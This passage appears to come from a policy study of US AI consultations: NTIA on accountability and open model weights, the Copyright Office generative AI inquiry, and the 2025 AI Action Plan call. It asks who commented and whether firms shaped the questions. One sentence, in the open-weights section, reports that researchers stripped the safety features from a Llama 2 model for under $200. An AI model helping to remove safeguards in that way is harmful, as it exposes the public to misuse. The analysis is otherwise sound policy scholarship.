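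NTIA published its report in March 2024 with eight recommendations. It advised federal agencies to use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed, which went further than SIIA or the Chamber had wanted. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reported that Davidson told reporters the government should require independent audits. NTIA also recommended work on how liability rules apply to AI, the subject SIIA had asked it to leave out.

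Opponents of regulation criticized the recommendations. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, said policymakers should rely on voluntary frameworks and businesses should hire more engineers, not more auditors and lawyers. The recommendations were not binding, however, and the Trump administration has since taken a different direction.

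NTIA compared AI accountability to financial auditing throughout the consultation. Davidson made the comparison at the launch and again in January 2024, when Nextgov's *NTIA wants ‘the whole lifecycle of accountability’ to assess AI systems* (2024) quoted him predicting a role for audits in AI. NTIA's report has a section on lessons from financial assurance. The comments may have influenced how strict the audits should be, but NTIA had decided before anyone commented that audits would be a large part of the answer.

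Goodman acknowledges that NTIA received many comments on copyright, but explains that the report is "largely silent" on intellectual property because other agencies were examining it. A footnote recognises the importance of consent and payment "without touching on the merits". This division of labour is reasonable, since the Copyright Office had told NTIA about its own work on AI and opened an inquiry into the subject in August 2023.

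Yet NTIA sometimes took a position on matters that others had to decide. More than 90% of the organisations that commented raised privacy, and the report calls for comprehensive federal privacy legislation, which only Congress can pass. NTIA had asked about a privacy law, and the president already supported one. NTIA referred copyright, the most common concern among individuals, to others. It had asked nothing relevant to copyright, and the president had no settled position for it to repeat.

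NTIA's inaction on jobs is harder to explain by pointing to another agency. The report's opening pages list the "destruction of jobs and the dignity of work" among AI's risks, but none of the eight recommendations addresses it. NTIA recommended workforce development only for people who evaluate AI systems. When it explained the limits of its report, it discussed copyright, privacy and openly available models, but not employment. Jobs were therefore a sidelined issue in this consultation, meaning one that many respondents raised but the agency neither asked about nor acted on.

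The report's chapter on what commenters agreed about follows the same pattern. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) groups the points of agreement under ten headings. The first, on potential harms, includes the individuals' worries, and the other nine cover matters such as evaluation, access to systems, standards, information and the role of federal government. NTIA described these as views held by a significant plurality, if not a majority. This more plausibly means a plurality of those who addressed NTIA's questions. It can hardly mean a plurality of all 1,447 comments, since most came from individuals who, as Imbue found, wrote more about harms than solutions. Organisations with policy staff were better placed to answer NTIA's questions than, for example, an illustrator with a single complaint.

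### Influence or agreement

The case best supports the prediction that issues raised mainly by individuals drop out. Individuals commented most on copyright and jobs, but NTIA had not asked about either issue and made no recommendation on them. There is no sign, however, that firms kept these issues off NTIA's list of questions. The Copyright Office's authority over copyright and Davidson's doubts about forecasting job losses are enough to explain much of the omission.

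The consultation only moderately supports the prediction that officials ask how to pursue a policy direction and take the direction itself as given. NTIA largely assumed that audits are valuable, but it asked openly whether they work without law and whether government should have any role. Some critics used those questions to raise objections.

The 2023 consultation does not support the central claim that firms have their greatest influence before publication. The known outside participants in the one session NTIA cited were not AI developers, the proposals NTIA highlighted came mostly from academics, and its final recommendations went against the stated wishes of two large trade associations. Emails from early 2023 could change this assessment. On the present evidence, an administration that already favoured audits asked how to carry them out, and several companies found the question acceptable.

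In June 2023, OpenAI and the Chamber stated their preferences in written comments to an administration that wanted "trustworthy AI". The next administration asked them a different question in 2025. The 2023 comments provide a baseline for studying whether firms change their reasons to suit the government in office, although one consultation under one president cannot show whether they do.

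## The 2024 US consultation on open model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. OpenAI keeps the weights of its main models private and lets customers use them through a website or a software interface. Other developers, including Meta, have published the weights of some models for anyone to download.

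NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that resulted from the consultation, describes what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can retrain the model for new purposes, good or bad. Researchers removed the safety features from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. The developer can't take the weights back or see what people do with them. Users can also run the model on their own computers, which helps hospitals keep patients' records private but also lets criminals work unobserved.

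On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA, to consult the public on the risks, benefits and regulation of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and to recommend a policy. The order defined these as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. This definition excluded the smaller image generators that people were already using to make sexual images of children, though NTIA covered them in its report.

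The White House had therefore chosen the subject before NTIA wrote any questions. To influence that choice, a firm would have had to lobby the White House before October. NTIA's notice mentions no meeting with a developer.

### Fifty-two questions in thirty days

NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February and accepted comments until 27 March. The request contained nine main questions, or 52 counting sub-questions. Topics included the definition of "open", risks, benefits, technical safeguards, licences and regulation.

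NTIA worded its questions even-handedly, asking about risks in one and benefits in the next. It asked whether open models could reduce equity in fields such as health care and criminal justice, and whether they could advance it. It also asked what role, "if any", the government should take in "supporting or restricting" the availability of weights, so respondents could argue for a subsidy, a ban or neither. This counts against the prediction that officials take a policy direction as given and ask only about means. The introduction was less balanced, with three paragraphs on benefits and one on risks.

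Few members of the public could have answered most of the questions, however. NTIA asked whether 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations was a useful long-term threshold for identifying risky models. It also asked which components testers need to "red-team" a model, which means attacking it to find its faults. A mother whose daughter's classmates had made fake nude pictures of the girl could have described that risk, but she probably couldn't have answered these two questions.

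Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, found that most respondents skipped most of the 52 questions and concentrated on one or two, and that some seemed confused. Databricks, a cloud data company that favours open models, was one of the few to answer everything. Aaronson does not report how many respondents answered each question, and NTIA had told people they could skip questions and raise others. Still, a company with policy staff can supply evidence on all 52 questions rather than just one or two.

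One sub-question shows how this can affect a final document. NTIA asked how long an open model takes to match a closed one, which variables that interval depends on, and how the interval and the variables would change. In an endnote, NTIA quotes eight replies, five of them from companies. Stability AI, which releases open models, said the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at a year and a half, and Meta thought no general estimate was possible. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested asking the developers directly, but warned that they might not want to say. NTIA then recommended that the government track this interval, which it called the "policymaking runway".

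NTIA had good reason to ask the people who had the figures, but this left officials dependent on interested companies for many of the facts. That is a mild form of information capture, and it doesn't require biased questions. NTIA could have reduced the problem by adding a few plain questions to the technical ones, such as whether a company should be free to release a powerful model that it can never recall.

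### Who replied

After removing duplicates, Aaronson counted 326 comments, slightly fewer than NTIA's figure of 332. Individuals sent 241 of them (74%), firms 30, think tanks and research bodies 25, non-profit groups 17, trade associations 9 and others 4. Firms and trade associations together sent 12% of all comments and 46% of those not from individuals. The 46% is close to their share of the organisations in NTIA's 2023 consultation on accountability.

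The total was less than a quarter of the 2023 figure. The difficulty of the questions may have contributed, but the subject was also narrower and the comment period shorter.

Of the 241 individuals, 81 were anonymous, though some gave initials or a profession. Many of the 81 strongly supported open-source systems. Aaronson points out that anonymity makes it hard to understand how people reached their opinions. It also makes it impossible to tell whether a supporter of open models works for a company that releases them.

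Most commenters supported openness, often while acknowledging risks. The wider public may not have agreed. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23% supported open-sourcing powerful models, 47% opposed it and 30% didn't know. Respondents were told that supporters spoke of sharing AI's benefits and that opponents spoke of biological weapons. This framing may partly explain the 47%, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the commenters were not typical of the public.

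NTIA did little to reach anyone else, as far as Aaronson could tell. Davidson announced the consultation in December 2023 at the Center for Democracy and Technology. He promoted it again on 21 March, six days before the deadline, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a security think tank. Both audiences already followed technology policy. Aaronson found no evidence of round tables or of work with other groups, though she says there may have been some. NTIA's report mentions two public events with policy and technology experts.

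### Developers on both sides

The companies' positions broadly followed what they sold. OpenAI said there was room for both open and closed models and noted that it had released some weights itself. But it argued that keeping other weights private had let it study and reduce risks it discovered after a model's release. It also told NTIA that its control over access had helped it disrupt hackers linked to foreign states. NTIA observed that those hackers had been using a closed model even though open ones existed.

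Databricks wanted developers to be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level", meaning the weights of the most advanced models. GitHub, which hosts software and models, said the evidence did not justify government restrictions. Engine, which represents start-ups, wanted rules to depend on how people use AI rather than whether a model is open. Google and Microsoft were harder to classify because they released some models openly and kept others closed.

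Developers were divided, so general sympathy for the AI industry can't explain NTIA's conclusions. NTIA recommended no restrictions on open weights for the time being, which suited Meta and Databricks. But it also wanted the government to keep the option of restricting them later, which open developers had reason to dislike. Closed developers had reason to dislike another of its proposals, that the government encourage audits of certain closed models, or require them where it had the authority.

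Many respondents agreed that NTIA should look at "marginal risk", the extra danger that open weights add to what closed models and older technologies already make possible. Under this framing, an open model that repeats instructions for making a poison adds no marginal risk if a search engine gives the same instructions, and the case for restricting the model weakens. NTIA also compared future open models with those already released. It acknowledged that, with this approach, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model was out, when nobody could withdraw it.

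The idea of marginal risk helped open developers, but others supported it too. NTIA's endnote on it quotes 17 respondents, including Meta, Microsoft and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, as well as consumer and digital rights groups and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. NTIA had already raised the idea in February, before it received the comments, when it asked how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models and other software.

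In his March speech, Davidson nevertheless presented marginal risk as something NTIA had "already learned". He said NTIA had also been encouraged to hear that openness was a "gradient" rather than a choice between open and closed. NTIA had used the word "gradients" in its own notice, citing work by Stanford researchers and a paper by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face may therefore have influenced the notice through published research, much as some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed would expect, but the evidence is weak because NTIA could have taken the same idea from the Stanford work.

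### The comments in the final report

Aaronson concluded that NTIA barely referred to the comments in its July 2024 report and gave no details of the public response. The Davidson speech was the only evidence she found that the agency had considered the comments.

NTIA wrote that its findings rested "in large part" on the comments and events. That statement alone is little proof that NTIA used the comments, but nine of the first 62 endnotes cite about 30 commenters by name, some at length. In the main text, NTIA discusses OpenAI's comment about hackers and reports some commenters' argument that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

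Aaronson's criticism is better supported when it comes to comments from individuals. Nearly all of those 30 commenters are organisations. NTIA wrote that "public commenters generally agreed" on using marginal risk, citing the 17 respondents in its endnote, all of them organisations or groups of researchers. It did not say how many individuals commented or summarise what they wanted. When Aaronson tried to ask why, NTIA staff arranged a discussion for October 2024 and then cancelled it.

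Her study can't show whether NTIA sidelined an issue that many individuals raised, because she focused more on who commented and how NTIA handled the process than on what people said. At least one civil society group, the Open Technology Institute, was satisfied with the result. In *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), the institute's policy director, Prem Trivedi, welcomed NTIA's broad approach. NTIA had quoted the institute's comment in its endnotes.

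### Australia and Colombia

Aaronson and Moreno compared this consultation with the Australian and Colombian ones. Australia has the smallest population of the three countries but received the most submissions. Of the 447 it published, 161 came from individuals, 106 from firms, 66 from universities and think tanks, 65 from non-profit groups and 30 from trade associations. Its town hall had 345 participants and its eleven round tables had 204, but the government did not release their names. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the "Robodebt" scandal may have raised interest. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded repayments from people on welfare.

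Firms and trade associations sent 12% of published submissions in the US and 30% in Australia, where the government made a greater effort to attract responses. Advertising a consultation widely reaches companies as well as citizens.

Colombia's consultation drew the narrowest group of respondents. Of the 73, 42 came from academia, 18 from the private sector and 3 from civil society organisations. The ministry had released its draft AI roadmap two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it.

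Aaronson and Moreno judged that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public but were not responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, whose government answered particular submissions in its interim response, including one from an anonymous individual, and set up a temporary expert group after respondents called for specialist oversight. The American and Colombian governments documented much less.

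### Ways of hearing from more people

Aaronson and Moreno recommend teaching people about AI, monitoring comment websites constantly, advertising consultations through trusted figures, and holding regular online town halls. They also propose holding policy hackathons, helping groups that seldom take part, and having officials tell commenters what they did with the comments. Such replies would most directly address the complaint about NTIA. Advertising would bring in more people but wouldn't change the 52 questions they were asked.

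They are also hopeful about software that lets large groups deliberate. In one trial with groups of 75, more than 80% of participants felt "more heard" than in an ordinary chat room. But participants can feel heard even when no official changes a decision, so the feeling is a poor measure of influence.

In her own paper, Aaronson favours citizen science, in which volunteers help gather data for research. She acknowledges that their data can be inaccurate or unrepresentative, but does not explain what volunteers would measure to help a government decide about model weights.

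Aaronson also describes citizens' assemblies, which invite a random sample of the public to hear from experts, deliberate and give their views. Because they are chosen at random, participants are less self-selected than people who answer open calls. Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University held a virtual assembly on AI in 2023 and used foundation money to pay 40 participants. They considered the use of AI with administrative records, health records, search histories and facial recognition. Aaronson says that France and the EU have also convened AI assemblies, but the sources she cites appear to concern ordinary requests for comment.

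There is little evidence that assemblies raise different issues from open consultations. Aaronson reports that when the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-governmental group, organised sessions with OpenAI, many participants worried more about losing skills and autonomy than about the safety of AI. NTIA did not ask about skills or autonomy in 2024. But this account is second-hand and the sessions were on another subject, so we can't infer from it what an assembly on open weights would have said. To test this properly, researchers would put the same subject to a random sample and to an open call, and let both groups add their own concerns.

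The organisers of an assembly also choose its questions. In December 2022 Meta and Stanford University brought together nearly 6,000 social media users from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment. Small groups agreed on questions for experts, but the organisers supplied the agenda, a list of 56 proposals with arguments for and against each. A firm that convenes an assembly can therefore set the agenda more directly than one that lobbies a ministry about its questionnaire.

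## The US Copyright Office inquiry into generative AI

NTIA left copyright to the Copyright Office, a part of the Library of Congress that registers copyrights and advises Congress on the law. The Office's inquiry covered generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Among the interested firms, AI developers wanted to train models on other people's books, pictures and songs without permission, while publishers and record labels wanted them to get permission and pay. A question that helped one group would therefore often hurt the other. Film studios took a position between the two.

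Most of the dispute is about fair use, the part of US copyright law that lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances, such as quoting a novel in a review. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of it the user took; and the effect on the work's market or value. Developers don't have to license or pay for the works they train on if training is fair use, but if it isn't, those that trained on unlicensed works have infringed a great many copyrights. Judges decide how the present law applies and only Congress can change it, so the Office could offer no more than an opinion.

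### Four listening sessions

The Office told two senators in December 2022 that it would issue a notice of inquiry, so the idea predated its public events of 2023. Artists had reached the Office by November 2022, when two of its senior lawyers joined an online town hall hosted by the artist Karla Ortiz. The Office mentions both contacts in the footnotes of the notice, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (Federal Register, 2023).

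In April and May 2023 the Office held four online listening sessions, one for each broad kind of creative work. Nearly 90 people spoke, and more than 4,100 tuned in, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Copyright Office Hears from Stakeholders on Important Issues with AI* (2023). Both groups of firms took part:

- Literary works and software, 19 April. The transcript, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Literary Works, Including Software, Listening Session* (2023), lists Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It also lists the Association of American Publishers, the News Media Alliance, the Authors Guild, the National Writers Union and the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners of all kinds.
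- Visual art, 2 May. The image-generator company Stability AI, Adobe, Getty Images, artists' organisations and individual artists attended, as Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Holds Listening Session on Copyright Issues in AI-Generated Visual Works* (2023) reports.
- Film and video games, 17 May. Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Hosts Listening Session on Copyright in AI-Generated Audiovisual Works* (2023) names the Motion Picture Association, the Writers Guild of America West and the gaming platform Roblox.
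- Music, 31 May. Universal Music Group, the record labels' trade association, Spotify, several AI music start-ups and a songwriter appear on the agenda, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Music and Sound Recordings Listening Session* (2023).

Dividing the sessions by art form affected what officials heard. Several speakers at the literary session defended training as fair use. Nobody did so outright at the music session, where the AI start-ups said they were willing to buy licences, according to Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Holds Listening Session on Copyright Issues in AI-Generated Music* (2023). Authors Alliance, a non-profit group that favours fair use, thought the choice of participants or industry norms might explain why.

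The moderators at the literary session asked broad questions about which AI tools people used, how the systems worked, how AI was affecting each industry, and what people thought of the Office's guidance on registering AI-assisted works. The speakers themselves brought up licensing schemes, antitrust law and pirated training data.

### Topics that came back as questions

Officials said publicly that they planned to draw on the sessions when writing their questions. Andrew Foglia, who hosted the first, told the audience that the Copyright Office might seek written comments on "questions our panelists raise". After the last session, the Office wrote that the issues raised would "directly inform the questions asked in the notice". NTIA made no such statement about either of its consultations.

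The notice appeared on 30 August 2023 with 34 questions and 32 numbered sub-questions. It identified four issues: the use of copyrighted works in training, copyright in what AI systems produce, liability when the output infringes, and the imitation of artists' identities or styles. The notice partly matches what was discussed in the sessions.

| Topic at a session | Who raised it | Question in the notice |
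|---|---|---|
| An antitrust exemption, so that writers can negotiate licences together | National Writers Union, Authors Guild | Should Congress consider "an antitrust exception" to help collective licensing? (10.2) |
| Commercial use of datasets that non-commercial groups collected | Copyright Alliance | How does fair use apply when such datasets or models later become commercial? (8.3) |
| Opt-in instead of opt-out | A visual artist | Which of the two should the law require? (9) |
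| Too many works to license | Andreessen Horowitz | Is advance consent feasible, given the volume? (9.3) |
| Patchy state laws against imitating a voice | Music Artists Coalition | Should Congress create a federal right? (31) |
| Authors' moral rights to credit and to object to harmful uses | National Writers Union | None directly |
| Affordable bulk registration of writing on the web | National Writers Union | None |
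| Official best practices for training models | Matthew Sag, a law professor | None |

The antitrust match is the closest because it concerns one specific remedy in almost the same words. Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild said in April that "we may need an antitrust exemption", and four months later the Office asked about one. This is better evidence of influence before publication than in either NTIA consultation, but it concerns a writers' union and a writers' association, not publishers, record labels or AI developers.

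Other questions that match speakers' remarks have plausible sources besides the speakers. For its question about datasets, the Office cited a September 2022 Forbes article about Stable Diffusion, an image generator that university researchers helped to develop and a company then used. For its question about opt-outs, it cited press reports of tools that some AI companies already offered. It also asked about extended collective licensing, which lets one body license works even for owners who are not its members, and which the Office had written to Congress about in 2017. Several questions raise issues already in court. The notice lists seven lawsuits, mostly by authors, artists and programmers, and Getty Images is the only large company suing. The lawsuits may therefore have done as much as the speakers to put training data on the agenda.

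The Office also changed the ideas it borrowed. Keith Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance had called the use of non-commercial datasets in commercial products "data laundering", and the Office asked about the practice without using the phrase. The National Writers Union wanted freelancers to be free to organise as workers, but the Office asked only about negotiating licences. Edward Hasbrouck, who spoke for the union, also asked officials to consider moral rights throughout the inquiry. They came close to the subject only once, when they asked whether creators who have sold their copyright should still be able to object to training (9.5). That right would help individual artists against the publishers and labels that own their work.

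Less is known about the Office's private contacts. It held "dozens of meetings" with trade groups, technology companies, creators and academics, but describes them only in general terms. At the April session, the publishers' lawyer, Terry Hart, offered to arrange one-on-one demonstrations of how publishers use AI, and Kupferschmid made a similar offer for creators. If firms influenced the questions in ways the transcripts don't show, they would have done so at meetings like these.

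### Consent, remedies and licences

In question 9 the Office asked whether copyright owners should have to consent before their works are used for training (opt in) or have a means to object (opt out). Both options give owners some control. Developers who consider training fair use think owners have no such control, and the Office helped rightsholders by not including that answer. But an opt-out also lets developers use any work until its owner objects, and the British government later preferred this approach in its own consultation. The omission did little harm because the Office had just asked about fair use in question 8, with five sub-questions.

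In question 9.4, the Office asked what remedies should be available when a developer ignores an objection, and whether existing remedies for infringement would be enough or the law needed "a separate cause of action", meaning a new ground for suing. Under either option, ignoring an objection would be unlawful. At the time, objecting mostly meant adding a tag or file to a website, which crawlers could disregard. A developer that wanted compliance to remain voluntary had to reject the question's premise. Relying on existing remedies also suits large publishers better than freelancers, because owners generally must have registered a work in time to get statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. The National Writers Union had complained that registering most web content was "prohibitively burdensome".

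The Office was more careful about licensing. Question 10 begins "If copyright owners' consent is required", which leaves open whether it is. Its five sub-questions ask how licensing might work, including through a compulsory licence, which would let a developer use a work without consent for a fee fixed by law. Publishers would then lose the right to refuse, and developers would have to pay. Companies that already sell licences replied at length. Developers could use question 13, which asks how a licensing requirement would affect "the development and adoption of generative AI systems". It invites estimates of the cost to AI companies. The inquiry has no exact counterpart on what unlicensed training costs authors, although questions 1 and 8.5 cover part of that.

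The consent and remedies questions thus lean towards rightsholders, while question 13 leans towards AI developers. Respondents could still answer any of these questions as they wished, and the Office asked in its last question for issues it had missed.

### Ten thousand comments

The Office extended its deadlines to 30 October for first comments and 6 December for replies. In *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments*, Gupta and Ilin counted 10,371 comments, about seven times as many as NTIA received in its accountability consultation. They work for Cornerstone Research, a litigation consultancy, and used a language model to classify the comments before people reviewed the results.

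Of the total, 9,788 comments had no detailed document attached and often ran to only a few sentences. Gupta and Ilin call the other 583 "expert comments". An attachment is a poor test of expertise, since a songwriter may know a great deal about licensing and explain it without attaching a document. The label matters because about 91% of the comments without attachments were negative about AI in this context, compared with 52% of those with attachments. Gupta and Ilin describe the longer set as "more meaningful", which gives less weight to the opinions of 94% of respondents because of their format.

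Among the longer comments, three quarters of those from content creators were negative, compared with about a fifth of those from technology companies. 242 of the longer comments addressed fair use, and 39% of these argued against applying it to training. Gupta and Ilin interpret this as widespread support for fair use, but that doesn't follow, because they don't say how many of the remaining 61% were in favour and how many were neutral. Roughly 42% of the comments they analysed on whether AI-assisted work should qualify for copyright were neutral.

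*U.S. Copyright Office’s Questions about Generative AI*, a column by the law professor Pamela Samuelson in Communications of the ACM, gives a better idea of the arguments. Samuelson read fewer than 100 comments and did not choose them at random. She also co-wrote one of the comments and chairs the board of Authors Alliance, but her summary covers the main companies on both sides.

Google, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI were all defending copyright lawsuits. They told the Office that training does not exploit the expression in a work, and supported this with detailed explanations of the process. The Business Software Alliance, which usually sides with copyright owners, agreed with these firms. It added that if an output does infringe, the owner should sue the user whose prompt produced it. But in 84% of the 210 longer comments that addressed liability, the commenters thought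 the model's developer should be liable. Most copyright industry and creators' groups said that training infringes copyright, that AI output competes unfairly with human work, and that the Office should reject an opt-out. The Motion Picture Association rejected both the view that all training is infringement and the view that all of it is fair use. Samuelson suspects that studios want to use generative AI themselves.

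The two sides also disagreed about disclosure. Rightsholders wanted records detailed enough to show whether a developer had used a particular work. Developers objected that this could expose trade secrets or be impractical. Anthropic suggested that "model cards", short published descriptions of a model, could provide some of the information. Universal Music wanted fines for companies that fail to label AI output, while developers preferred voluntary labels.

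In the April transcript, Sy Damle, a lawyer for Andreessen Horowitz, argued that a model learns statistical facts about language, which nobody owns, and that even collective licensing could not cover so much text. Hart answered that a developer copies the book at some point, whatever it then does with the copy, though he considered it harder to say whether fair use excuses the copying. Supporters of fair use relied on the Google Books case, in which Google scanned whole books to make them searchable. Kupferschmid replied that Google had not copied books to make new books, and that there was no licensing market then, whereas publishers now sell licences for AI training.

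Hart and Damle disagreed more about which part of the technology should matter legally than about the technology itself. Chris Mohr of SIIA, whose members include both publishers and technology companies, said he had a hard time finding much of Damle's description inaccurate.

### Lost work

Copyright does little for an illustrator who loses clients to an image generator that never copies a recognisable picture of hers. Speakers told the Office about such losses. Rasenberger described a writer who had already lost 75% of her income, and warned that AI could take the entry-level journalism jobs in which many authors start. Participants in the visual art session said graphic artists were losing work too. The author Tracy Chabala raised a more basic objection, saying that she and her friends in the humanities were asking why things needed to go faster at all.

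The Office asked how generative AI was affecting creators, and mentioned in a footnote that the technology was an issue in that summer's Hollywood labour disputes. It did not ask about remedies for lost work outside copyright law, such as retraining, income support or limits on replacing staff.

The Office's legal remit explains much of this. The Copyright Act requires it to study and advise Congress on copyright "and related matters", while other parts of government handle employment policy. But "related matters" is a loose phrase, and the Office relied on it to ask about labels for AI output and about voice and likeness, which it acknowledged copyright does not generally protect. A question about contracts between artists and the companies that hire them would not have been much further from copyright. Like NTIA, the Office never asked what to do about illustrators' lost work, and that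 omission was therefore partly a choice, though a defensible one for an office of copyright lawyers.

### From the questions to the reports

The Office published its findings in three parts, listed in its *Artificial Intelligence Study*. In Part 1, of July 2024, it recommended a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance. Performers had raised the problem at the sessions, and the Office had asked about it. In Part 2, of January 2025, it maintained that purely AI-generated work cannot be copyrighted and saw no need for new legislation. That disappointed the AI music companies, which had said in May 2023 that they could not sell songs effectively without some protection.

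The Office released a pre-publication version of Part 3, on training, on 9 May 2025, saying that members of Congress and others had asked about it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* summarises the Office's conclusion that some training may be fair use and some may not. The Office also accepted that AI output can harm authors by flooding the market for a type of work, such as romance novels, even when it copies no particular book.

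The argument that AI would flood the market appears throughout the inquiry. Rasenberger warned in April 2023 that AI-generated works would "flood the market", and speakers for screenwriters, directors and broadcasters said something similar in May. In question 8.5, the Office asked how to measure market harm, and one of its three options was competition with the market for a "general class of works". It adopted a version of that option in Part 3. Authors and studios may have persuaded it, or its lawyers may have started from the statute, which mentions a use's effect on the potential market. The Office's agreement with rightsholders predates the sessions. It was already cautious about fair use in 2021, when it concluded that case law did not make all text and data mining fair and recommended only a narrow exemption for researchers.

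### The charge of bias

In June 2026 Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that the Office "has not been a neutral advocate". His Techdirt post links to *Captured*, a paper by the campaign group Public Knowledge. The charge seems plausible. Copyright owners use the Office's services every day, while people who rely on fair use seldom need to register anything. Officials who spend their careers among rightsholders may come to see permission as the norm. The two options in question 9 would fit that view.

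In the Office's defence, it gave developers and their investors places at the sessions and asked about fair use at length. It found some training to be fair use, and it refused copyright in machine-made work even though film studios and software companies wanted easier registration of AI-assisted work. It also heard from its critics, including John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, who spoke at the film session. His *Remarks by John Bergmayer at Copyright Offices Copyright and AI Listening Session* (2023) raised deepfakes, rights in a person's voice, and AI work passed off as something else. The Office later asked about imitated voices and labelling.

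An open process can still produce slanted questions, so knowing who got a place at the sessions is not enough to tell whether the questions were neutral. The inquiry's questions were only slightly slanted, and the transcripts contain no evidence that a publisher or record label caused the slant.

### Fair use after the report

President Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the Office, the day after Part 3 came out. Many people connected the two events, but the timing is weak evidence because Trump had dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, two days before he dismissed her. Perlmutter sued, and on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left in force a lower court's order that temporarily restored her to office (Mount 2026, *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*). The administration has since urged an appeals court to let it remove her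 while the case continues, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. Earlier in June 2026, the House passed the bill Mullin wrote against, which would let the president appoint the Register with the Senate's approval.

The administration also sided with the developers on the law, as some of them had asked it to in their comments on the White House's AI Action Plan. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting fair use in the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI. In a September 2026 Techdirt column, Mike Masnick agreed with the brief but distrusted the motives behind it, noting that the federal government had seldom defended fair use before and had often supported strong copyright. The change of president had thus moved the executive branch towards the developers, but the Copyright Office's report had not changed and was still marked as a pre-publication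 version in August 2026.

Neither document binds the courts. Anthropic and Meta each won on the training question in June 2025, but the judges limited their rulings to the facts before them, and the judge in Anthropic's case treated the company's store of pirated books as a separate matter. Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that the training question was still unsettled in late November 2026. The TRAIN Act, one of the bills in Congress, would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work, a subject the Office had asked about in question 15.

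## The White House call for comments on its 2025 AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the Biden order that had led to NTIA's consultation on model weights. Three days later he signed a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It committed the US to sustaining its "global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so.

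On 6 February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the plan should contain. OSTP's notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), had no numbered questions, whereas NTIA had asked 52 about model weights. The notice gave an aim, a list of topics and a deadline of 15 March, and mentioned no earlier meetings or listening sessions.

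### An aim in place of questions

OSTP asked which actions would sustain American dominance in AI and ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". President Trump's statement of policy in his executive order had not mentioned burdens on business, although he called existing AI policies barriers elsewhere in the order. OSTP also told respondents that Biden's order had hampered companies' ability to innovate. Respondents who thought Biden's order was too weak would have had to start by disputing that claim.

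OSTP suggested about twenty topics, which fall roughly into four groups:

- Building AI: chips, data centres, energy, model development, open-source development, and research.
- Using AI: applications in business and government, procurement, and education and the workforce.
- Safeguards: explainability and assurance, cybersecurity, data privacy and security, risks, regulation and governance, and technical and safety standards.
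- Markets and other countries: innovation and competition, intellectual property, national security, international collaboration, and export controls.

OSTP's list of topics left out discrimination, children's safety, elections, compensation for people harmed by AI, and state AI laws. Respondents could raise any other relevant topic, so an omission mattered less here than in a questionnaire. The list did include intellectual property and the workforce, which NTIA had largely left out of its questions in 2023.

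A consultation's stated aim can steer responses even when respondents don't have to answer set questions. Suppose a nurse thinks her hospital's AI triage tool underrates patients' pain. She can write under "risks" that hospitals should stop using it. But the officials reading her letter are looking for ways to promote American AI dominance, so she might be more persuasive if she argued that hospitals will adopt AI faster once nurses trust it.

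Some organisations presented their own priorities as ways to meet the government's goals. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard study of the comments, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) quote the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which warned that the government would achieve none of its desired outcomes unless AI systems were trustworthy and fair. Public Knowledge (2025) promised that its priorities, including publicly owned AI infrastructure, would "secure American competitiveness". The advocacy group ARI (2025) defended the government's AI Safety Institute as a protection for national security. *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), from the policy research non-profit IAPS, offered ways to "deny advantages to adversaries". New America, a think tank, was more willing to change the subject and warned of the "Dangers of Technopoly".

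These groups may have been sincere. ARI's worry about AI and biological weapons, for example, is a security argument under any president. A researcher could find out how much the 2025 call's aim changed what organisations wrote by comparing their 2025 comments with their answers to OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which the Biden administration wanted to "harness the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI".

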